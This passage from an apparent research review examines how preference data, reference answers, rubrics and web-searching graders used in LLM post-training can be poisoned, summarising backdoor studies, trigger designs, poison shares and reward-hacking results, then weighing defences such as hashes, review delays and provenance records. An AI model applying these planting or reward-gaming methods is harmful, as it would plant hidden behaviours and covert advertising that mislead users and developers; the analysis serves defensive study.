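The paper treats 0.5% plus 1% as the same budget as 1.5% in one stage, but the percentages are of datasets of different sizes. For the 4,500 refusal examples, 0.5% is only about 23. If the preference dataset had its usual 42,500 pairs, the combined attack was slightly more successful with about 450 planted items than the attack on DPO alone was with about 640.

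In this study, DPO alone reached 100% success with 2% of randomly chosen pairs poisoned, less than half the share Pathmanathan and colleagues needed with older models. This is some evidence that newer models haven't become resistant to poisoning, but it doesn't necessarily mean they are easier to poison, because the two studies measure success differently.

Clean DPO after poisoned fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but a small amount of poison in the preference data brought the backdoor back. A developer who tests each dataset separately could conclude that both are harmless. The order of the stages also mattered in runs that ended with PPO. A clean DPO stage in the middle suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor so well that a poisoned reward could no longer revive it, while a backdoor planted during DPO persisted.

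### Triggers that ordinary users supply

Most of these backdoors need a fixed phrase, so they suit an attacker who plans to type it but not one who wants to influence strangers. Dutta and colleagues instead trained models to respond to anger. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry remarks, grouped similar ones and took the most typical remark from each group. They then added these remarks to violent requests and swapped the labels so that the harmful response was marked as preferred.

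When 1% of the preference pairs used for DPO were poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 71.7% of violent requests that came with an angry remark not used in training. It was trained on only 100 different remarks, each repeated about four times. With 10% of the pairs poisoned and 2,000 remarks, the rate was 85.6%. Choosing the remarks at random instead of by group lowered these rates to 62.4% and 63.4%.

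Much of this harm may have little to do with anger. The same model gave harmful responses to 23.7% of normal prompts. When the researchers trained it with "SUDO" as the trigger instead, it gave harmful responses to 47.8% of the angry requests, although they didn't contain that word. A more cautious estimate of the anger trigger's effect is therefore the roughly 24 percentage points it added to the rate from an unrelated backdoor.

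Even so, the result suggests that an attacker can target a kind of situation. For example, the blender company might try to reach people frustrated with lumpy soup, however they phrase their complaint. None of these studies tested a commercial version of this attack.

### What a web attacker could reproduce

The attackers in Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, and Dutta and colleagues swap labels in the developer's dataset, which somebody posting on a forum can't do. *Best-of-Venom* and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also give the attacker control of complete preference pairs, including both responses and the label. The latter paper mentions planting content on websites as a possible route but doesn't test it.

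A forum user with several accounts could imitate some of this by asking a question that contains the trigger, posting two answers and casting the deciding vote. Doing so 212 times is plausible for questions about blenders, but much less plausible for requests for help with violence, because moderators would remove them. The backdoor experiments on harmful requests are therefore better evidence about dishonest annotators than about web attackers, even though the poison shares in those experiments are among the lowest.

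It is also unclear how these shares would apply to a larger dataset. One per cent of SHP is 3,500 pairs, but 1% of *WorldPM*'s 15 million would be 150,000. The company might need far fewer than that if what matters is the number of honest comparisons involving the brand. Hillel and colleagues' experiment with chatbot votes gives this view some support, because adding thousands of ordinary examples did not remove the effect. None of the experiments in the table below increased the amount of clean preference data while keeping the number of planted pairs fixed.

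| Study | What the attacker does | Poison share | Result | What a web attacker would lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best-of-Venom* | Adds complete pairs and fine-tuning examples | 1% of Reddit pairs (4.6% in a second dataset), plus 2.3–5.1% of fine-tuning data | 18 of 24 attacks succeed | Direct control of labels |
| Rando and Tramèr | Adds a trigger to prompts and swaps labels | 0.5% for the reward model, about 5% for the policy | Harmful responses after the trigger | Direct control of labels |
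| Tong and colleagues, web case | Adds a rare word to top-graded responses | Up to 10% | Average grade rises from 1.31 to 2.33 out of 5 | Control of the model being graded |
| Tong and colleagues, strongest case | Also changes grades and chooses the items | 10% | Average grade rises from 1.51 to 4.90 | Control of labels, items and the model being graded |
| Fu and colleagues | Rewrites winning responses and adds a trigger to prompts | 3% | Mentions rise by 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model | Control of other people's questions |
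| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Adds a trigger and swaps the labels of the most useful pairs | 0.5% | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5, against 2.3 with random pairs | Control of labels, and a model trained on the clean data |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Supplies complete pairs about AI | 10% | 30% and 7% success | Direct control of labels |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Poisons fine-tuning, then swaps labels for DPO | 0.5% of refusal examples and 1% of pairs | 100% success in one model | Direct control of both datasets |
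| Dutta and colleagues | Adds angry remarks to violent requests and swaps labels | 1% | 71.7% harmful responses with new remarks | Direct control of labels |

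## Are rewards based on reference answers or live web searches safer?

A reward that compares a final answer with a reference doesn't depend on votes, tone or praise, so most of the attacks described so far wouldn't work on it. However, it is only as reliable as the reference. If a developer extracts the reference from a web page, the page's author can make a wrong answer earn reward, provided the policy sometimes gives that answer.

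### Why a fixed rule helps

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* argues in a short appendix that rule-based rewards resist poisoned preferences because they use no outside preference labels. The paper does not test this argument, and it notes one exception, which is when a developer spreads training over strangers' computers, some of which may send back poisoned responses.

Rule-based checkers also rarely accept a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, although the checkers rejected 7 to 14% of correct answers on average.

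These figures assume that the reference is right, which isn't always true even without an attacker. According to one estimate in the review, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, are wrong.

### Eight answers and a false reference

Suppose the blender company publishes a guide claiming that a blender needs at least 1,200 watts to make smooth soup, which happens to rule out its cheaper rivals. The true figure, let's say, is 500. A pipeline like Webscale-RL turns the guide into a question whose reference answer is 1,200 watts. GRPO then samples eight answers from the policy, gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and compares them:

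advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of the eight answers is 1,200 watts, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The matching answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. Training then makes the answer with the positive advantage more likely in future and the seven with negative advantages less likely, including any that correctly said 500 watts.

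If none of the eight answers matches, every reward and every advantage is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a single match would get an advantage of +0.875 and the other answers −0.125. The attack would still work, but a rare match would have less influence than under GRPO.

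The attack depends on how often the policy already gives the planted answer. The table shows the chance of at least one match, assuming this frequency stays the same until the first match.

| How often the policy gives the planted answer | One group of eight | Five groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 33% |
| 10% | 57% | 98.5% |

A common misconception or a plausible round number would therefore work better as a planted answer than the name of an unknown product. The company could look for mistakes to plant by testing its questions on a public model similar to the developer's.

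Gupta and Joshi describe a result that shows most wrong references can be harmless. It comes from a method that uses the policy's most common answer to a question as the reference. At the start of training, only 37% of these references were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong reference.

A match may be easier in pipelines that train the policy to continue a page, like Reinforcement Pre-Training. If the blender's name already appears three times on the page, the fourth mention is easy to predict. But the policy might then learn only to repeat a name already in its context, which wouldn't help the company when a user asks about soup.

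### Random and deliberate errors

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a checker's mistakes with two rates. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that earn reward, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that don't. They combine into one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

If the errors are random, the policy still learns when J is positive, only more slowly. It learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

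The formula also gives a rough idea of what a false reference does. On the question about watts, no correct answer is rewarded, so the false negative rate is 100%. If 10% of the policy's wrong answers are 1,200 watts and so are rewarded, then J = 1 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.1, and training moves the policy away from the truth on that question. But if only 1% of the questions have such false references and the checker is otherwise perfect, J across the whole dataset is still about 0.99, and the result of a general accuracy test would hardly change.

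Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 mathematics test. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. A Llama model, however, collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed.

Checker errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also rewarded any response containing a chosen word. With a correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, because a model that began every response with it got full reward even when its answer was wrong. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because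 the model learned to write Python code and make up the code's output.

A planted reference also follows a pattern, but a narrower one, because it rewards one answer to one question. The company could broaden the pattern, making it more like the keyword case, by publishing many pages that all produce its brand as the reference answer. The policy might then learn to name the brand whenever it is unsure. Questions without planted references would limit this, because naming the brand gets no reward on them.

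Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a planted reference in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced some of the correct references with the wrong answer the model gave most often, so the policy could always produce a match. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the references had little effect on test scores. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models' scores fell once half the references were wrong.

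The blender company cares less about those test scores than about whether the policy learned the wrong answers. In mathematics, Llama apparently learned many of them, since it earned nearly as much reward during training when most of the references were wrong as when all of them were correct. But Rahman and colleagues replaced references throughout the dataset, and did not test whether a single false claim would carry over to differently worded questions.

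Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, disputed earlier claims that wrong references do little harm. They found that at least 16% of the answers in a dataset that was supposed to contain only wrong ones were correct. After removing those, they trained a Qwen mathematics model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than the same model trained on correct references, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. With 10% wrong references, the drop was 1.5 points.

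Random reference answers were worse still. When Zhu and Kang used arbitrary whole numbers as references, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. This is consistent with the experiment with reversed rewards, because 60% of the questions there still rewarded correct answers, which a random reference almost never does. The group-relative formula may explain why the model got worse instead of just failing to learn. Most groups contain no match, but a careless guess that happens to match gets a very large advantage.

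Zhu and Kang also looked at mistakes that people make naturally. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. Training on the uncorrected examples lowered five models' scores by 5 to 12 points.

Some evidence of robustness may come from flawed tests. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains to the model having seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so their estimates of how many wrong references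 a policy can tolerate may be too high for other models.

### Poisoned rubrics

Rubrics give an attacker more opportunity than reference answers do, because a correct response can earn extra points for naming a product. In the earlier soup example, a complete answer earned 8 points, or 10 if it also recommended the company's blender. Suppose all eight sampled answers are complete and one names the blender. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same values as under a right-or-wrong reward if only that answer were correct. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bonus of 0.2 points would have the same effect as one of 2 when the answers are otherwise equal.

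Answers usually differ in other ways, which shrinks the bonus for naming the blender but doesn't remove it. If four of the eight answers leave out the safety advice and earn 5 points, the one that names the blender gets +1.75, and the other three, which are equally good but don't name it, get +0.67.

A rubric can also take points away. About 26% of the criteria in the ARES dataset by Li and colleagues have negative weights. If the company's guide warns against a rival's blender, the warning might become a penalty for recommending it. This helps the attacker because a policy rarely names an unknown brand but may well name a famous rival. If three of eight otherwise equal answers recommend the rival and lose 2 points each, their advantages are −1.29 and the others' are +0.77.

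Gupta and Joshi discuss a study in which reversing the meaning of rubrics cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving out criteria did much less harm. In another study they discuss, researchers gave judge models eight hidden biases, and the policies learned to exploit six of them within 68 to 478 training steps. A rubric criterion that favours a brand resembles such a bias only if it appears across many questions, and a single guide to soup, for example, would influence only a few.

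A better judge model wouldn't necessarily help, because an accurate judge applies a rubric more consistently even when the rubric rewards the wrong thing. In another study from the review, a strong judge applied its rubrics accurately, but other judges without rubrics preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

### A backdoor with correct reference answers

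An attacker who can add whole questions to the training data doesn't need to falsify a reference answer. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the checker unchanged and poisoned only the prompts, writing them so that harmful responses were more likely to earn reward than refusals. They added 200 poisoned items to each of three datasets covering mathematics, science and programming. Each dataset had 8,000 to 13,000 examples, and the average poison share was about 2%.

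They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO, with eight responses per prompt and five passes over the data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models refused harmful requests about as often as models trained on clean data. When the trigger was present, they gave harmful responses to between 60.5% and 76.3% of requests, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% of the same requests for models trained on clean data. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics gave harmful responses to 67.1% of requests with the trigger, compared with 15.6% after clean training. It scored 65.0% on ordinary mathematics and the clean version scored 64.7%, so a mathematics benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

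In follow-up tests, Guo and colleagues varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of planted items fixed, and the backdoor worked about equally well. This suggests that the number of planted items mattered more than their share, as in the pretraining experiments with 250 documents. They had chosen planted items whose rewards varied most from one response to the next in other models. Without this selection, the backdoor's success rate fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on three tests. That fits the group-relative formula, since the policy learns from a group of responses only if their rewards differ.

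This attacker supplies complete training items and chooses the exact wording of each prompt, which is much more control than somebody who can only post online has. Pipelines like Webscale-RL and ARES write their own questions from documents, and the long instructions that this backdoor needs would probably be lost when a document is rewritten as a question. The science dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, comes from web content, but the researchers added their items after its makers had collected and refined it. A more realistic route is to upload a poisoned dataset to a public repository and wait for developers to download it.

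Checking final answers would also miss the attack in Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), *Thought-Transfer*. They altered only the written reasoning in a fine-tuning dataset and kept the questions and correct answers. The trained models then inserted advertisements and other planted content into answers on unrelated subjects, with success rates above 70%. The attack targeted supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, but many developers fine-tune on such reasoning before they begin RLVR.

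### Graders that search the web

Some claims have no stored reference answer, so developers increasingly check them against retrieved documents, as the Qwen team noted. If the documents come from a live search, an attacker only needs to get a comment into the search results during training, rather than into a dataset.

The best evidence on how easily such a comment can influence a model comes from research agents, which search the web many times and write a report with sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions covering 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17 to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved.

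In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent also retrieved at least one user-written page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions. An attacker therefore doesn't need to predict how someone will phrase a question, because one comment on a popular page can reach many related searches.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues picked the user-written page that each system retrieved most often on each topic. They added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the search engine's short extract for that page. They added the words after the search engine returned the extract and before the agent received it, so the words never appeared on the live web.

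| Result with one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs where the page was returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The 38 to 51% success rate in the paper's abstract corresponds to the last row. Across all reports, the rate was 22 to 37%.

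The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. This was less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, yet 18 to 31% of the reports named the product. Results also varied by subject. When the agents retrieved the altered extract, between 45% and 100% of reports recommended an invented roadside assistance service, depending on the system, but at most 30% recommended an invented cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 46 reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

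A grader would probably find the same recurring pages. If it searched for evidence on soup blenders, one comment could influence its scores for many questions and for every answer in a group. But under GRPO, the comment matters only if some answers name the company's blender and the grader scores those answers higher than the rest.

The grader's searches might also help the attacker. A research agent starts from a broad question, such as which blender is best for soup, and finds many competing pages. A grader checking a claim about one blender might search for it by name, and if the product is little known, most of the results could be the company's own posts. Chatbots repeated more propaganda on subjects with little independent coverage, and a grader might have the same weakness.

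However, a grader can require evidence and give little weight to an anonymous comment, while a research agent looks for recommendations to include. Zhang and colleagues did not test graders. Their agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be harder to manipulate. They also didn't measure how long a planted comment would last before moderators removed it. An outsider who doesn't know when training will take place might have to keep a comment online for months.

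The choice of sources may matter as much as the choice of model. Across the same 176 questions, user-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in reports from OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers couldn't attack either system without posting false content on the live web, and citations don't include everything a system reads. Still, if a grader used sources as selectively as OpenAI's agent appears to, a Reddit comment would have few chances to affect a score.

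## Which checks keep planted content out of reward data?

Before training starts, a developer can check that a page hasn't changed since somebody vetted it, wait for moderators to remove bad edits and votes, record who wrote each item, and choose sources carefully. These checks stop some low-effort attacks, but they are much weaker against a useful, popular answer from a blender company that hides its interest.

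### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a number that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, the usual choice, changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The dataset's maker computes a hash for each image when collecting it and publishes the hashes with the list of addresses. Anyone who downloads the images later recomputes the hashes and discards every file that doesn't match, including any pictures the blender company swapped in after buying a lapsed domain.

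A hash check works only if the hash covers the part an attacker can change. One set of hashes for LAION-5B covered only the text of each address and caption, so a swapped image would still have passed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added hashes of the images themselves. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the download requests they logged.

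Strict hash checks can discard a lot of harmless data. CC-3M had 3.3 million images in 2018, and 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A developer who required a match would have lost 1.8 million, or 62%, of the images still available. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures.

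A perceptual hash tolerates small changes of this kind, and COYO-700M came with one. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

Text has a similar problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a slight change in wording gives a different hash even if the meaning stays the same. A developer who hashed whole web pages would reject many because of a new date or advertisement, so it makes more sense to hash only the text of the answer.

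Developers can often avoid the problem by storing a copy of the text. The 15 million pairs in *WorldPM* contain at most 30 million answers. At a generous 5,000 characters each, these would take up about 150 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B's images. Copyright and privacy rules may still prevent a dataset's maker from sharing the copy.

A matching hash shows only that the content has not changed since somebody computed the hash. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide from cybersecurity agencies in eight countries including New Zealand, also warns that a matching hash does not rule out changes made before publication. If the company's guide to soup already praised its blender when the developer first copied the guide, the hash will still match with the praise included.

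Hashes that a dataset's maker adds years later also can't reveal earlier changes, because they are computed from whatever each address served at that time. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody saved the original image files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download, made after many of the images had changed.

### Giving moderators time

If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order, an attacker couldn't predict when the program would reach a particular one. The attacker would then have to keep the edit online for the whole copying period to be sure of success, and Carlini and colleagues estimate the benefit as follows:

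share of articles protected = 1 − (average time until editors undo a bad edit / time the copying takes)

Editors of English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to remove a bad edit, so copying articles at random times over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them. This assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore removed edits. Without random timing, an attacker who timed edits almost perfectly could get roughly half of them into the copy, because about half of the bad edits in the data lasted longer than five minutes.

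The researchers also propose holding the copy for a while and applying any corrections that editors make in the meantime. Extending the review time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the copy. The final version should accept corrections only from trusted moderators, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. A day's delay matters very little when training takes place months later, although somebody has to build and run the system.

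Both estimates leave out edits that nobody objects to. The blender company could add a reasonable sentence about blending hot soup, return a month later with a link to its own guide, and mention its product a month after that. Each edit might look like an improvement to a human reader. An extra day or even a month helps only if somebody notices the problem. Articles with few regular readers and languages with few moderators are less protected than the averages suggest.

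Wikipedia asks search engines not to index an article less than 90 days old unless an experienced editor has reviewed it. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, the foundation's data service flags these articles for its customers, who can leave them out. The service also supplies a model's estimate of how likely editors are to undo the latest edit, so customers can wait for the next version if the risk is high. The 90-day flag wouldn't cover a sentence added to an older article, and the model would probably give a polite, well-sourced sentence a low risk.

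### Applying the same ideas to votes

Forum votes could go through similar checks, though apparently nobody has tested them on reward data. The simplest is to copy only threads that are at least, say, six months old. This gives the forum time to find vote rings and readers time to outvote a few early fake votes. However, the developer loses recent material, and the attacker gets six more months to collect votes, so waiting helps only if the forum or its readers counter the fake votes.

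A developer can also match votes to the text that voters saw. Suppose the company's answer has 40 votes in March. In April the company adds a sentence recommending its blender, and by June the answer has 42 votes. A developer with copies from both months can pair the March text with the 40 votes, or the June text with the two votes that arrived since. Either way, the 40 votes for the original answer don't count toward the recommendation.

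Stack Exchange's edit history makes this fairly practical. On Reddit, a developer would need its own earlier copy of the comments or would have to leave out edited ones. Honest authors would lose some votes too, because many edits correct mistakes and the corrected text would start again with almost no votes.

Votes that a forum later cancels are harder to handle. Suppose the planted answer leads by 5 votes to 3 when the developer copies the thread, and the forum then cancels three of the answer's votes as fake. The true result is 2 to 3, so the label should be reversed, but a developer who copies the thread only once keeps the false label. It would be better to save a permanent copy of the text, which protects well against later tampering, but keep updating the votes, since a permanent copy of them preserves any fraud.

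Updating the vote totals would also let an attacker wait and then downvote the rival answer. Carlini and colleagues' rule for Wikipedia, which accepts later changes only from trusted moderators, would prevent this. But a developer who sees only vote totals can't distinguish a cancelled fake vote from an ordinary downvote, so the forum would have to publish its corrections or share them with developers.

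### Recording who wrote what

A provenance record can include an item's source page, collection time, author, and the history of the author's account. A developer can use the record to limit how much data comes from any one account and to find everything posted from a dishonest account, but the record doesn't block anything by itself.

Most existing tools keep records only for whole files or datasets. A developer who knows only that an author's work is somewhere in a dataset would have to delete the whole dataset to be safe. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) instead tracks each line of training data. When the developer's software writes a line to the dataset, the tool hashes the line and links the hash to the line's source and authors. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, removing an author by deleting the whole dataset discarded up to 101 times as much data as necessary, compared with 1.3 times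 using the line-level records. Tracking slowed processing by 1.3 to 4.0% with Hugging Face's data library and by 2.1 to 19.0% with the Datatrove library.

One line can have several sources, which suits pipelines that rewrite what they collect. If ARES produced a rubric from the blender company's guide, this kind of record could still link the rubric to the company's page.

Xue designed the tool for people who ask for their own work to be removed and who give their real names. The blender company would use several accounts and wouldn't disclose that they were linked. The tool also relies on the website to identify the author, so a developer can't use it to restore names that an old dataset has lost. Old datasets often have poor records. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets that found widespread errors in their stated licences.

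The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for attaching a manifest to images and other media. The manifest lists the file's origin and every edit, with a digital signature for each step. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) explains that forging a manifest is practically impossible under normal cryptographic assumptions, but that anyone can remove or replace one. A missing manifest is therefore only weak evidence of tampering. A valid manifest isn't evidence of honesty either, because a company can truthfully sign its own advertising photographs. The standard is also little use for plain-text forum answers that a crawler copies from a page.

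Official data feeds can supply details that a scraper would have to collect separately. Wikimedia Enterprise sends each article with the latest editor's name, number of edits, date of first edit and special rights, and any restrictions on who may edit the page. In one of its examples, an editor with 1,632 edits changed a table in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, and a model estimated a 72% risk that the edit would be reversed. The editor's note describes only a change of layout, so a developer who rejected every high-risk edit might lose some harmless ones.

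These details describe only the latest editor. If the company adds its sentence and an experienced editor then corrects a comma elsewhere, the article comes with the experienced editor's record. Wikimedia Enterprise warns that a single revision, even from a trusted editor, is weak evidence of quality, and that confidence should grow only as others revise the text.

### What governments recommend

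*AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most detailed official advice on poisoned web data. The US National Security Agency published it with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, and much of the advice builds on work by Carlini and colleagues. For datasets that consist of web addresses, the agencies recommend hashes of the content and ask dataset makers to download it again periodically and investigate any changes. For sites like Wikipedia, they recommend copying pages in random order or allowing a delay for review.

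They offer less help with general web crawls, which have no trusted curator and no original version to compare with. They suggest trusting material that appears on many sites, and advise organisations not to use a web crawl they can't check properly. Filtering at web scale is still, in their words, "a best-effort endeavor".

The agencies also want developers to sign the data they use for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and to log every later change in a database that nobody can secretly alter. This would help against a dishonest employee or a hacker who changes labels inside the company, but not against forum votes that were already fake when the developer collected them.

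The NCSC-NZ guide, dated March 2026, is the closest thing to a successor, although it covers the whole AI supply chain and treats web data in less detail. It revises an Australian publication, and the new material includes advice to quarantine and test outside data before using it, according to a summary by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026). The guide suggests automated scans for poisoning but doesn't explain how a scan would detect a paid recommendation in a good answer. It also describes full tracking of a dataset's changes as still under development.

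The 2026 guide cites the earlier guidance as confirmation that attackers are already poisoning training data. This somewhat overstates the earlier guidance, which calls such attacks a viable threat and explains how they could work but describes no actual case.

### Choosing sources and limiting contributors

Developers already choose their sources, usually to improve quality. The Qwen team's choice of Stack Exchange would also have excluded anything planted on Reddit or Quora. But a forum with better answers isn't necessarily harder to manipulate. The team suspects that Stack Exchange has so few very short replies because it is strictly moderated. Moderators who remove empty answers may still leave up a detailed one that names a blender, and if developers rely on a single forum, attackers can concentrate their efforts there.

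A developer who collects pages from the whole web needs a quicker way to judge sites. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts a domain's reliability from how editors use it as a reference across several language editions of Wikipedia. An attacker could also try to influence this prediction by adding references to its own site, and the Pravda network's links on Wikipedia show that unreliable sites do get cited there. A site can also keep its reputation after it changes hands. If the blender company buys the lapsed domain of a respected cooking site, an old list of trusted domains will still include it.

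Limiting how many pairs each account can contribute forces an attacker to use more accounts. In the earlier example with 100 honest comparisons, 300 planted wins gave the brand a bonus of 1.95 points. If the developer accepts at most five pairs per account, one account can produce a bonus of only log(1 + 10/100), or about 0.10, and the company needs 60 accounts to reach 1.95. The limit also removes good data, because experts who answer hundreds of questions reach it too. A limit per domain may work for raw web pages, but not for a forum, where all users share one domain.

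Another option is to use a pair only if the winner has a clear lead in votes. *WorldPM* suggests that this wouldn't harm the quality of the remaining data. Reward models trained on pairs with different leads had nearly the same average scores across its five tests:

| Lead in votes | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 70.3 |
| 3–5 | 71.3 |
| 6–10 | 71.3 |
| 11 or more | 70.7 |

The main cost is lost data, and usable pairs are already scarce because most Stack Exchange questions have only one reply.

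A minimum lead works well against an attacker with one or two fake votes per thread, but it can help one who buys more. Suppose only 30 of the 100 honest comparisons involving the brand have a lead of three votes, and the brand wins half of those 30. If the company buys enough votes for all 300 planted pairs to qualify, the bonus rises from 1.95 to log(1 + 600/30), or about 3.0, because the rule has removed most of the honest comparisons that kept it low. The extra votes might at least make it easier for the forum to find the voting accounts.

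### Having people and models check the labels

A developer can also have someone else judge the pairs again. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled similar pairs using the human decisions as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, looked for pairs it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times. They then used reward models and language models to check the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

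In a comparison of methods, human checking raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone raised it by 0.1. In a separate test, people improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they had additional guidance, search engines and AI assistants.

An annotator who uses a search engine might learn that soup doesn't need a 1,200-watt blender, but might also land on the company's own pages if nobody else has written about the question. A checker who judges only which answer is better has no reason to reject a planted answer when it is the better one.

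The automatic stage has the same weakness. One of its filters keeps a pair without a new label if the existing reward model already favours the chosen response, so a well-written answer with a brand name could pass easily. Liu and colleagues also found that reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back improved the reward model, which suggests that the process finds many ordinary mistakes. They didn't test it on deliberately planted pairs.

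### Requiring independent sites to agree

For general web data, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. A developer could apply a similar rule to reference answers, accepting a figure such as 1,200 watts only if several unrelated pages give it. If an attacker controlled 1% of relevant pages and the developer picked two at random, the attacker would control both about one time in 10,000.

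That calculation fails if one owner can easily create pages or if the developer searches for exactly the claim the owner has been repeating. In a simple count, the Pravda network's sites would appear as about 150 separate sources. The developer would need to group sites by owner and recognise copied articles, including press releases that honest news sites republish.

Requiring sources to agree also removes valuable material. Forum answers are usually unique, so requiring the same text to appear elsewhere would reject nearly all of them. Comparing claims instead of exact wording would keep more, but it requires a model to identify when two pages make the same claim. It would still reject correct information that only one expert has published. The rule therefore seems better suited to facts and numbers than to judgments about which forum answer is more helpful.

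The table shows how much of this rests on tests against an attacker, as opposed to measurements of cost or data quality.

| Check | Evidence about attackers | Evidence about cost or quality |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hashes | Cryptography prevents a practical swap if the original hash is sound | 1.1 million of 2.9 million CC-3M images still match |
| Perceptual hashes | Earlier research shows how to fool them | They tolerate resized or re-encoded images |
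| Random copying order and delays | Estimates from past Wikipedia edits, with no live attack | No measurement |
| Delayed or corrected forum votes | None | None |
| Line-level provenance | None | Xue measured processing speed and unnecessary deletion |
| Source choice and minimum vote leads | None | *WorldPM* measured reward model accuracy |
| Limits per account | Cost estimates for chatbot rankings, not reward data | None for reward data |
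| Checking labels with people and models | None | Liu and colleagues measured reward model accuracy |
| Agreement between sites | None | None |

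## Can poisoned preferences be found or outweighed once they are in the data?

If the blender company's answers pass every earlier check, they become a few hundred ordinary-looking preference pairs among hundreds of thousands. The developer can try to find them, or accept that some will remain and limit their effect on the reward. Researchers have tested both approaches, but mostly against attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

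### Why planted replies look normal

The planted replies in *Best-of-Venom* closely resembled popular ones, partly because PaLM 2 had written them to do so. The researchers measured high similarity between the planted replies and the originals in both wording and meaning, and concluded that a developer couldn't easily filter out the planted replies by looking for unusual text or by grouping similar texts.

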